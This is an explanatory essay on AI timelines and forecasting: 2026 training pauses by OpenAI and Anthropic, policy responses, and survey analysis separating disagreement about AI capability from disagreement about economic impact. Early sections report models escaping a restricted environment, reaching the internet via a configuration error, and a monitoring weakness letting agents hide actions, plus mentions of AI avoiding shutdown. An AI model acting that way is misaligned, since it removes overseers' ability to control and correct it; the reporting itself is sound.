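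His plan, which he called "pacing the frontier", has three steps. First, companies let outside evaluators work among their staff. Next, companies and governments in democratic countries agree on standards and limits. Those governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He didn't ask anyone to halt training, and under his plan any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The essay didn't itself delay anything, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Zvi welcomes the evaluators but finds that neither company has given them the full access an employee has.

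However, the companies have stopped some of their own work. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused in August after an unreleased model escaped its restricted environment. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), gives the dates. OpenAI paused again for 11 days in September after another model used a configuration error to reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* describes Anthropic's decisions.

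| Decision in 2026 | How long | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses trial-and-error training of its latest models for release (August) | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Delayed training |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | 11 days, to 1 October | Delayed training |
| Anthropic postpones the first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Delayed training |
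| Anthropic keeps each new frontier model out of research on improving later ones | 14 days after training | Limits AI's help with research |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | No published end date | Limits use but not development |

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its systems. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before it resumed training. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research separately found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They hadn't checked OpenAI's repairs when they reported the weakness in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

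Anthropic's postponement is harder to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date, and that Anthropic released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The article accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement could get it into legal trouble. But the reason Anthropic gave there was to protect the model from theft, a narrower aim than pacing the industry.

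METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. At that pace, a year brings about as much progress as 23 months did at the old pace. Even if the six-week postponement stopped all progress while it lasted, the year would still bring about 20 months of progress at the old pace.

The 14-day wait is smaller still. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei with a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits plus the six-week postponement make about four months, well short of the year or two that Amodei wanted. Amodei also wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days, which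 would add 12 to 18 months over six generations. By his own measure, the law might achieve a good deal, much more than Anthropic's voluntary wait. These delays are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with older models while they wait.

### Governments and voters

President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports. His Executive Order 14409 also rules out compulsory licensing of new models before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. In September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The accord may make a future slowdown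 easier to verify, but it hasn't delayed, limited or stopped the development of any model.

States have not agreed to slow down either. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help prevent a crisis but does not restrict research.

A much stricter bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September, is before Congress. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until new safety rules were ready, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, above that threshold. The ban would also cover AI that showed warning signs of superintelligence, such as evading commands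 to shut down, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. Anyone who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari called on them to make a pause and a ban their first priority. A vote is now more likely, but the law is still not very close. The present bills will lapse in January when the new Congress begins, so members will have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto any that pass, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

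Local voters have had more direct effects. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that voters considered roughly 45 ballot measures on data centres in November and passed about 33 that restricted them. Voters were mostly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. These measures limit where companies can build, and could delay AI if enough places adopt them. They are poor evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence, because people can object to a data centre for these reasons even if they think AI is a passing fad.

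### How expected effects change the chance of arrival

The belief that AI would have enormous effects makes people more likely to build it. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, and compare them with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chip companies came to plan around it because they expected to fall behind if they didn't keep up.

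The same belief also leads some people to oppose building transformative AI, and even to propose prison sentences for doing so. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes how the companies warn about the race while raising money to compete in it. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the announcement, but investors did not seem alarmed.

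Good technical news could therefore make AGI less likely to exist by a given date. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance that people could build AGI by then and a 60 per cent chance that they would if they could, which makes her overall forecast 42 per cent. A breakthrough raises the first figure to 90 per cent but frightens governments so much that the second falls to 40, so her overall forecast drops to 36 per cent. If the breakthrough instead attracted more money without causing much alarm, her forecast would rise.

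Whether AGI is built depends partly on what people expect it to do, and they may be wrong. If investors and legislators all agreed with Ben that AGI would change little, investment would fall and so would demand for a ban. AGI might then arrive later, or never, even if Ben was wrong about its effects.

To the extent that expectations are accurate, though, the chance that people build AGI and the size of its effects are not independent, and a forecaster can't just multiply the average of one by the average of the other. Suppose AGI is equally likely to add 8 points or 1 point to annual growth, and has a 40 per cent chance of being built on average. Multiplying the averages gives:

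0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8 points

Now suppose that large effects attract investment, so that people build AGI with a 60 per cent chance if it would add 8 points and a 20 per cent chance if it would add 1. The expected effect is:

0.5 × 0.6 × 8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 2.5 points

If large effects mainly attract opposition, so that the two chances are swapped, the figure is only 1.1 points. The evidence so far suggests that they attract investment more than opposition, since money has kept arriving and the pauses have lasted only weeks. A serious accident could quickly reverse that.

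## Which of the two questions do experts disagree about?

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). In October 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham offered an explanation for gaps like this: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought forecasters differed mainly about how fast AI's abilities would improve, and much less about how quickly firms would adopt AI or how well it could replace human work. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) quotes his claim and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion.

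Cunningham's explanation fits many of the published numbers. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists fourteen forecasts with their assumptions. The lowest, such as Acemoglu's, are mostly about AI like that of their own time, and the highest assume that AI will do nearly everything. The best example for his side is a paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who vary the kind of AI in a single economic model and keep the economics the same. If AI learns to do every task within twenty years, growth in their model rises about tenfold, to 18 per cent a year.

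But a list of papers shows the kind of AI that economists chose to study, and they may expect something else. Ege Erdil led work on an Epoch model that predicts 30 per cent growth by 2035, yet he said he didn't personally expect such growth in the United States over the next ten years. Economists can also disagree when they study much the same AI. Aghion and Bunel put their own inputs into Acemoglu's formula and got ten times his answer.

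Some people accept that AI will become very capable and disagree only about its effects. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Charles Jones expects AI's abilities to keep growing very rapidly but to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, an AI researcher who gives a 65 per cent chance of explosive growth once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks debates an economist who doubts it. Their disagreement does not depend on when they expect such AI to arrive.

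To find out which question divides experts, someone has to put both questions to the same people.

### Asking both questions at once

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They usually combine the AI company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts". The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid most of the experts $100 an hour. Respondents gave the probability of each of three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. They then forecast the economy taking everything into account, and again assuming each scenario in turn.

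| Scenario | What AI can do by the end of 2030 | Economists' mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; driving a taxi anywhere a person could | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Most mental and physical tasks, better than people; research that used to take years, in months or days; helping in any home or factory | 14.0% |

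An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. As in Grace's survey, the AI doesn't have to be in use, so slow adoption should lower the growth forecasts but not affect the probabilities.

The programming part of the slow scenario already looks out of date, given Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon, although METR's tasks are tidier than freelance work. The housework the scenario describes is further off.

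The respondents' median forecasts for annual growth in American GDP are below. "2030" means the average for 2025 to 2029, and "2050" means the average for 2045 to 2049.

| Group | 2030, everything considered | 2030, rapid scenario | 2050, everything considered | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
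| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

All of these medians are far below explosive growth. The economists expect AI that outperforms people at most tasks to bring growth a little below that of the postwar boom. Still, by their figures, the American economy would be 25 per cent larger in 2050 in the rapid scenario than in their overall forecast.

Their main reason for expecting so little is slow adoption. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that they also mentioned shortages of chips and electricity, ageing populations, trade wars and the difficulty of sustaining double-digit growth in a rich country. Some thought GDP would suffer if many people stopped working. The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to write about scientific breakthroughs instead.

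Economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61 per cent, and AI experts gave them 62 per cent. Their median forecasts for growth in 2050 under the rapid scenario differ more, by 1.8 percentage points. This suggests that the two groups disagree more about how much AI would affect growth than about whether it will be built.

The Forecasting Research Institute gave its regular expert panel a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and the results were an even clearer case. The panel's computer scientists gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 15 per cent, while its economists gave it 20 per cent. Yet the computer scientists expected the scenario to bring faster growth by 2050, at 5.5 per cent a year compared with the economists' 4.0 per cent.

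However, forecasts differ more within each group than between groups, which a comparison of medians doesn't show. In the main survey, the middle half of AI experts forecast growth of between 3.1 and 10 per cent in 2050 under the rapid scenario.

### Dividing up the disagreement

To measure disagreement among individuals, Karger and colleagues used a calculation that works like a lottery. It first picks a scenario, using the experts' average probabilities. It then picks an expert, favouring those who think that scenario likely. Finally it picks a growth figure from the range which that expert considers possible in the scenario. Repeating the lottery many times gives a spread of growth figures, and the variance measures how wide the spread is. (It is the average squared distance from the mean.)

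The figures vary for four reasons:

- Each expert is unsure how much the economy will grow, even in a given scenario.
- Experts expect different amounts of growth in the same scenario.
- The scenarios have different average growth, and each expert is unsure which scenario will happen.
- Experts give the scenarios different probabilities.

The second reason is a disagreement about how much transformative AI would matter, and the fourth is a disagreement about whether it will be built. The other two reasons are uncertainties that would remain even if everybody agreed.

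In symbols, Y is growth, I is the expert and R is the scenario. R equals 1 in the rapid scenario and 0 otherwise, because the researchers merge the slow and moderate scenarios for this purpose. E means an average, V means a variance, and a vertical bar means "given". Then:

V[Y] = E[V[Y | R, I]] + E[V(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + V[E[Y | R]]

The first term is the experts' own uncertainty within scenarios, and the second is their disagreement within scenarios. The third comes from the distance between the scenarios, and it splits again:

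V[E[Y | R]] = E[V[E[Y | R] | I]] + V[E[E[Y | R] | I]]

Here the first part is each expert's uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and the second is the experts' disagreement about how likely each scenario is. For the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, the four terms make up 78.7, 16.1, 4.9 and 0.3 per cent of the total variance.

| Forecast | Disagreement about effects | Disagreement about capability | Experts' own uncertainty |
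|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, growth in 2030 | 16.1% | 0.3% | 83.6% |
| Economists, growth in 2050 | 19.4% | 0.3% | 80.3% |
| Economists, share of adults in the labour force in 2050 | 39.7% | 0.2% | 60.2% |
| AI experts, growth in 2050 | 31.1% | 0.4% | 68.4% |

Disagreement about effects seems to be roughly fifty times as large as disagreement about capability. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and that their views on the pace of AI progress explain very little of that disagreement.

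### Why capability counts for so little

The economists disagreed about the pace of AI progress. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of 16.8 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 60 per cent or more. For the rapid scenario, the corresponding figures were 6.7 and 20 per cent. Given this spread, the 0.3 per cent attributed to these differences is surprisingly small.

Suppose two economists' probabilities for the rapid scenario differ by 20 percentage points. If both think rapid progress would add 1 point to growth, their growth forecasts differ by 0.2 points. If both think it would add 10 points, their forecasts differ by 2 points. Their disagreement about AI is the same in both cases, but it hardly affects their forecasts in the first.

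Appendix B of the paper confirms that the calculation works this way. With only two scenarios, the last term in the second equation simplifies to:

Disagreement about capability = (gap between the scenarios' average growth)² × variance of the experts' probabilities

The gap is squared, so a gap ten times as large makes the disagreement a hundred times as large. Karger and colleagues don't report the gap, but their other figures imply it. The total variance of the economists' 2030 forecasts is 2.23, and the two terms that depend on the gap make up 5.1 per cent of it, or about 0.114. Those terms sum to the squared gap times 0.14 × 0.86, the average probabilities of the two scenarios, so the gap is about 1 percentage point of growth.

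If the gap were 10 points and nothing else changed, disagreement about capability would be about twice as large as disagreement about effects. The two would be equal at a gap of about 7 points. Cunningham could therefore go from wrong to right just because economists all expected the rapid scenario to have a larger effect, even if their opinions about AI progress stayed the same.

In a made-up example from the paper, one forecaster gives the rapid scenario a 40 per cent chance and expects 8 per cent growth in it, while the other gives it a 10 per cent chance and expects 6 per cent growth. Average growth differs by more than 5 percentage points between the two scenarios. Disagreement about capability accounts for 11 per cent of the variance, and disagreement about effects for only 3 per cent. The method can detect disagreement about arrival only if arrival would make a large difference.

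The survey's result is more than an artefact, because the small gap reflects what the economists believe. On average, they think AI better than people at most tasks would add about a percentage point of growth by 2030. To anyone who believes that, whether such AI arrives matters fairly little for GDP. But the economists disagree about whether it will arrive, and the 0.3 per cent is easy to misread as evidence that they agree.

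The method also gives little influence to people like Anna, who think AGI is unlikely but would have very large effects, over the gap that determines how much of the disagreement is attributed to arrival. She and Ben differ by a factor of eight on both the chance of AGI (her 10 per cent against his 80) and the growth it would add (her 8 points against his 1). Yet if they were the only two experts, the same calculation would attribute about 85 per cent of their disagreement to effects and 15 per cent to arrival. For the world with AGI, the lottery picks Ben eight times as often as Anna, so average growth there is only 1.8 points, not far from Ben's figure.

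### Problems with dates and scenarios

The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth forecast for "2030" covers the years from 2025 to 2029. Someone could expect the rapid scenario to come true in the autumn of 2030, expect growth of 30 per cent soon afterwards, and still forecast ordinary growth until the end of 2029. The 1-point gap may therefore be small partly because the forecast period ends before most of the effects could begin.

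The forecasts for 2050 allow plenty of time for AI's effects to appear, but they are worse at separating the two questions. The slow scenario specifies what AI can do in 2030 but not in the following twenty years. If one economist expects AGI in 2040 and another expects it in 2090, they will probably forecast different growth for 2050 even when both assume slow progress until 2030. The calculation counts this as disagreement about effects. Some of the 19.4 per cent for 2050 must therefore be disagreement about capability, and nobody can tell how much from the published figures.

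Merging the slow and moderate scenarios affects the result only slightly, because the economists' median growth forecasts for them were close, at 2.0 and 2.6 per cent. Of the 16.1 per cent for 2030, 10.5 points come from disagreement within the merged scenario, where one economist may be thinking mostly of slow progress and another mostly of moderate progress. Even if the relative odds they gave the two scenarios varied widely, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, separating the scenarios would move fewer than 2 of those 10.5 points into disagreement about capability.

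Karger and colleagues note that people may interpret the same scenario differently. Each scenario combines mental abilities with physical ones, so two people who assume "rapid" progress may imagine different technology, one with excellent robots and one without. One of them may also expect AI to far exceed the scenario's minimum. Either difference would make disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics. They think the effect was small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by imagining faster progress in mental abilities and slower progress in robotics.

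They also suspect that respondents kept their forecasts too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently beside each question. This would shrink the gap between the forecasts for different scenarios. The researchers also capped growth at 10 per cent so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate the variance. At least a quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of 10 per cent or more for 2050 in the rapid scenario, so the cap affected more than a few outliers. It reduces both kinds of disagreement, so its overall effect on the comparison is unclear.

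Finally, the researchers had to discard answers that contradicted each other. For example, an economist might give the rapid scenario a 40 per cent chance, expect 8 per cent growth in it, and be nearly certain that growth will be between 2 and 3 per cent overall. No forecast for the other scenarios could make those answers consistent. People are more likely to make this mistake if they think rapid progress is likely, so discarding their answers may hide some disagreement about capability. The share of economists' answers that were incoherent is given as 11 to 21 per cent in the paper's text, but about 6 to 16 per cent in its table. For growth in 2030, the table lists 7 per cent of economists' answers and 22 per cent of AI experts' answers as incoherent.

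The exact ratio of fifty to one shouldn't be taken seriously, but other evidence suggests that Karger and colleagues are right about economists. Those who gave the rapid scenario an above-median probability had only slightly higher overall growth forecasts than the rest. In their written reasons, economists mostly discussed adoption, demography and institutions. The median probability of the rapid scenario was 20 per cent among economists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and 10 per cent among those in the main survey, but the median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5 per cent in both groups. The two samples contain different people, but if the pace of AI progress were the main issue, doubling the probability of the rapid scenario would probably have changed the growth forecast more.

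Cunningham's claim could still be true of people who expect explosive growth, few of whom took part in the survey. For them, the gap between scenarios would be well above 7 points. If Erdil and another believer in explosive growth disagree about growth in the 2030s, it is probably because they disagree about when AI will be able to do the work.

Their disagreement with most economists is harder to classify. The median economist expects growth of 3.5 per cent in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, while some growth models produce 30 per cent or more. Much of that difference is about economics. However, the models assume machines that can do all or nearly all work, and the rapid scenario covers only "most" tasks. If the tasks AI can't do limit growth as much as Jones thinks, the last few could account for a large part of the difference, and whether AI will learn to do them is part of the question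 of whether transformative AI will be built.

### Disagreement about catastrophe

People may disagree about extinction for different reasons than they disagree about growth. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The institute asked them to work out why they disagreed, but neither side moved far towards the other (Rosenberg, 2025, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*).

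The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI could acquire resources, copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer to one of these top questions would close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap. This only weakly supports the view that the two sides disagree about something other than near-term capabilities, because the average includes the chance that nothing alarming turns up, in which case nobody has much reason to change their mind.

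The sceptics and the worried group gave closer estimates when asked about a longer period. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) highlights that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of severe harm from AI over that period was 30 per cent, and the worried group's was 40 per cent. This question also counted outcomes short of existential catastrophe, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, so the wider definition may explain some of the agreement.

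Even so, many of these sceptics clearly don't think AI is harmless. They may think dangerous AI will arrive after 2100, which would be a disagreement about arrival, or that it will arrive sooner but take centuries to displace people, which would be a disagreement about impact. A forecast for the next thousand years can't show which view they hold.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a normal technology, disagree publicly with the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. Their disagreement is largely about whether "strong AGI" is near, though it can look like one about impact. In a joint essay in late 2025, members of both teams agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if people developed and deployed it soon. The second point is close to the conditional claim.

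But they agree partly because of the word "deployed". Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that deployment takes a long time, and the sentence is about a time when it has already happened. Both teams could sign the sentence and still disagree about what would follow if a laboratory announced strong AGI tomorrow but hadn't yet released it.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper listed by the business school INSEAD, examines how "doomers" and "boomers" argue about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast. It sorts their premises into definitions, facts, causes and values. On extinction, the two sides differ mainly about causes, especially whether people can design a complex system to behave as they intend or whether its behaviour emerges in ways that nobody chose. On jobs, they differ about whether the history of earlier technologies is still a good guide. Both are mostly disagreements about impact,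 since a boomer can expect superintelligence next year and still trust its designers. Guests on one podcast are a poor sample of experts, but they make these arguments in long conversations, without a questionnaire that fixes which scenario they should assume.

### Who disagrees about what?

| People who disagree | What they mainly disagree about | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, with each other | Impact | Fairly good for growth up to 2030, weaker for 2050 |
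| Economists and AI experts | Impact in the long run; they give similar odds of rapid progress by 2030 | Fairly good, from two surveys |
| People who expect explosive growth, with each other | Probably arrival | Weak, since few of them took part in the survey |
| Most economists and people who expect explosive growth | Both | Depends on whether AI can do the last few tasks |
| People worried about AI catastrophe and sceptics | The risk by 2100, for reasons that could involve either question | 22 people in 2023 |
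| The *AI 2027* and "normal technology" teams | When strong AGI will arrive, and how fast people could deploy it | Their own joint essay |

Most economists in the survey give rapid progress by 2030 a low probability, as Anna might, and expect modest effects from it, as Ben does. If they were certain of the rapid scenario, their median growth forecast for 2030 would rise from 2.5 to about 3.3 per cent. Evidence of what happened at a company that used AI would therefore do more to persuade them that it will transform the economy than evidence that rapid progress is coming.

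## How can forecasters keep the two questions apart?

Karger and colleagues could compare disagreement about AI's abilities with disagreement about its effects because they asked about each separately.

### Three forecasts instead of one

Sarma and colleagues describe stages in which a capability first exists, then people use it, and then society changes. Forecasters need a separate question for each stage, and each later question has to assume an answer to the one before.

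| Forecast | A question that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Capability | By the end of 2035, will AI exist that can do 90 per cent of today's desk jobs as well and as cheaply as the people paid to do them? |
| Deployment | If so, will AI be doing at least half of that work by the end of 2040? |
| Impact | If it is, will American unemployment pass 10 per cent in any year up to 2045? And if it isn't? |

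The capability question needs this much detail because people fill in missing details differently. In 2019 *Forecasting AI Progress* asked about machines "collectively" able to do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. A thousand specialised programs could meet that definition, so a respondent who imagines one general system is forecasting a different, and probably later, event.

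The blogger Scott Alexander answers the first two questions separately in *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 50 per cent chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. He calls the time from that point until AI actually does half of them the "diffusion gap", and gives a 25 per cent chance that it will be under three years and a 50 per cent chance that it will be under ten. Medians don't generally add up, so these figures don't imply a median date of 2044 for AI doing half of those jobs. To find that date, he would have to work through the combinations, such as AI becoming intelligent enough in 2027 with a twenty-year delay, or in 2045 with hardly any.

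Forecasters can't tell from usage figures alone what AI is able to do. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026), which models how AI might cause a recession, multiplies the share of tasks that AI could do by the share of those that firms hand over to it. With middling assumptions of 60 and 80 per cent, AI does 48 per cent of all tasks. AI would do 10 per cent of all tasks if it could do half of them and firms used it for a fifth of those, but also if it could do only an eighth and firms used it for four-fifths of those.

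A separate question about impact keeps the two questions apart only if it assumes that transformative AI has been built. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports its expert panel's first surveys, which covered capability, use and impact. The experts gave a 32 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium" such as the printing press. The question didn't assume that transformative AI would be built, so a low figure could reflect doubt about its arrival or its impact.

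### Checking that the answers agree

A forecaster's overall forecast must equal the weighted average of her conditional ones:

P(outcome) = P(AGI) × P(outcome if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(outcome if no AGI)

Suppose Clara answers the questions in the table, where "AGI" is short for AI that passes the first one. She gives AGI a 30 per cent chance of existing by the end of 2035. If it does, she thinks there is an even chance that AI will be doing half of the work by 2040. She puts the chance of high unemployment at 90 per cent if it is and 30 per cent if it isn't, which averages 60 per cent. Without AGI, she puts the chance at 5 per cent. A journalist then asks for her overall forecast of high unemployment, and she says 10 per cent. But her other answers imply:

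0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 21.5 per cent

She has to change something, and each of the simplest repairs commits her to a different view.

| What Clara changes | From | To | What she then believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall chance of high unemployment | 10% | 21.5% | The risk is twice what she told the journalist |
| Chance of AGI by 2035 | 30% | 9% | AGI is probably further off |
| Chance of high unemployment if AGI exists | 60% | 22% | AGI would do much less to jobs |

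Lowering the 5 per cent wouldn't be enough, because even at zero the total is 18 per cent. She can't tell from the arithmetic which answer was wrong, but she now has to decide whether her reassuring 10 per cent came from doubts about arrival or doubts about impact, a question she may never have asked herself.

Forecasters can also do a quicker check, because an overall forecast has to lie between the conditional ones. Any overall figure from Clara below 5 or above 60 per cent would be a mistake, however likely she thought AGI was.

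The rule works for probabilities and means, but not for medians. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20 per cent chance and is sure that growth would be 12 per cent with it and 2 per cent without it. Her mean forecast is 4 per cent and her median is 2 per cent, and both are correct. So nobody can check the median growth forecasts in Karger and colleagues' survey by averaging them. It is easier to ask for the chance that growth will exceed a given level, such as 5 per cent.

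Published forecasts seldom include enough figures for a full check, but even two can be useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study of whether six years of AI progress might soon happen in two. Experts in AI forecasting gave this a median chance of 20 per cent, and superforecasters gave it 8 per cent. The estimate rose to 18 per cent on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. This must be the superforecasters' estimate, since the experts' was already higher. To be consistent, the superforecasters could give such AI a chance of at most about 44 per cent, because 0.44 × 18 is about 8. The chance would have to be lower if the speed-up could also happen without such AI. These figures are medians, so the limit is rough. The superforecasters also doubted the effects of such AI, since they thought it would probably not produce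 the speed-up even if it were built.

### How wording mixes the questions

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. High-level machine intelligence covers every task, while full automation of labour covers every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second date should hardly be later than the first, but it is 69 years later.

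Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labour "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". That would make the gap a forecast of slow adoption, but it isn't what the survey asked. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, both definitions told respondents to think about feasibility and not adoption. Grace and her colleagues don't know what caused the gap, and they list several possibilities:

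- Respondents may have counted adoption anyway when they thought about whole occupations.
- They may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before forecasting full automation, they had to consider four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and name one that would be among the last to go.

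The jobs they expected to be automated last are slight evidence against the explanation about physical work. The most common category was computing and mathematics, followed by science, and management was also in the top five. Thinking hard about a difficult job, perhaps their own, may have made complete automation seem further away.

The first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), already showed the gap. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results.

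| Survey taken in | 50% chance of machines that can do every task | 50% chance of machines that can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The answers also depend on the format of the question. In 2023, researchers asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability gave it a 50 per cent chance within 17 years. Those asked for the probability by particular years gave it a 50 per cent chance within 34 years. The published date gives both formats equal weight. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must also choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

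A survey could partly address this by asking each person both questions and, if their dates are far apart, asking why. Their reasons would show who had taken adoption into account.

The choice of scenarios can also affect forecasters' answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had to choose among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Yarrow Bouchard objected to having only these three options in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). Bouchard thought even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, because its AI could do much of the work of software engineers, research assistants and novelists. Panelists who expected far less progress had no way to say so, and the lack of a lower option might have raised everybody's estimates.

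Defenders of the survey replied that experts were asked which scenario would best match reality, so "slow" also covered anything slower. They read the scenario as describing AI that does some of the tasks in these jobs without replacing the people. They added that the experts gave the slow scenario only 28 per cent, so most of them evidently didn't find it too ambitious. Bouchard answered that the results can't show whether the options influenced the experts' answers, and this seems right. The survey could easily have included a "less than any of these" option.

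Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum also pointed out that the institute had reported the answers as probabilities, when the question asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. The institute corrected this. An expert who is sure that 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid" could answer 23 per cent, and so could one who thinks there is a 23 per cent chance that everyone will choose it and a 77 per cent chance that nobody will. Only the second expert sees a real chance of progress that everyone would call rapid.

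Asking the two questions separately can also change which groups seem to disagree, and about what. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and Anthropic staff for *The AI expectations gap*. Among the staff, 91 per cent expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. Over half of the staff, but 5 per cent of American workers, expect it to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their own current work. People who expect AI to do more of their own job also expect higher unemployment, and this link is about equally strong in both groups.

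The staff and the public therefore seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, whereas the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues disagreed mainly about its effects. The two results are compatible, because one survey asked about jobs and the other mostly about growth, and an AI company's employees are an unusual group. The 39 and 5 per cent are also a reason not to ask about "capability" in general, since many people evidently find it easier to imagine AI winning a Nobel Prize than doing their job.

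### What conditional forecasts can't do

Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never comes true. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study put the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 at 14 per cent on average. If they are right, there is an 86 per cent chance that nobody will be able to score their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario. Forecasters know this, so they have less reason to take care over an answer that will probably never be scored.

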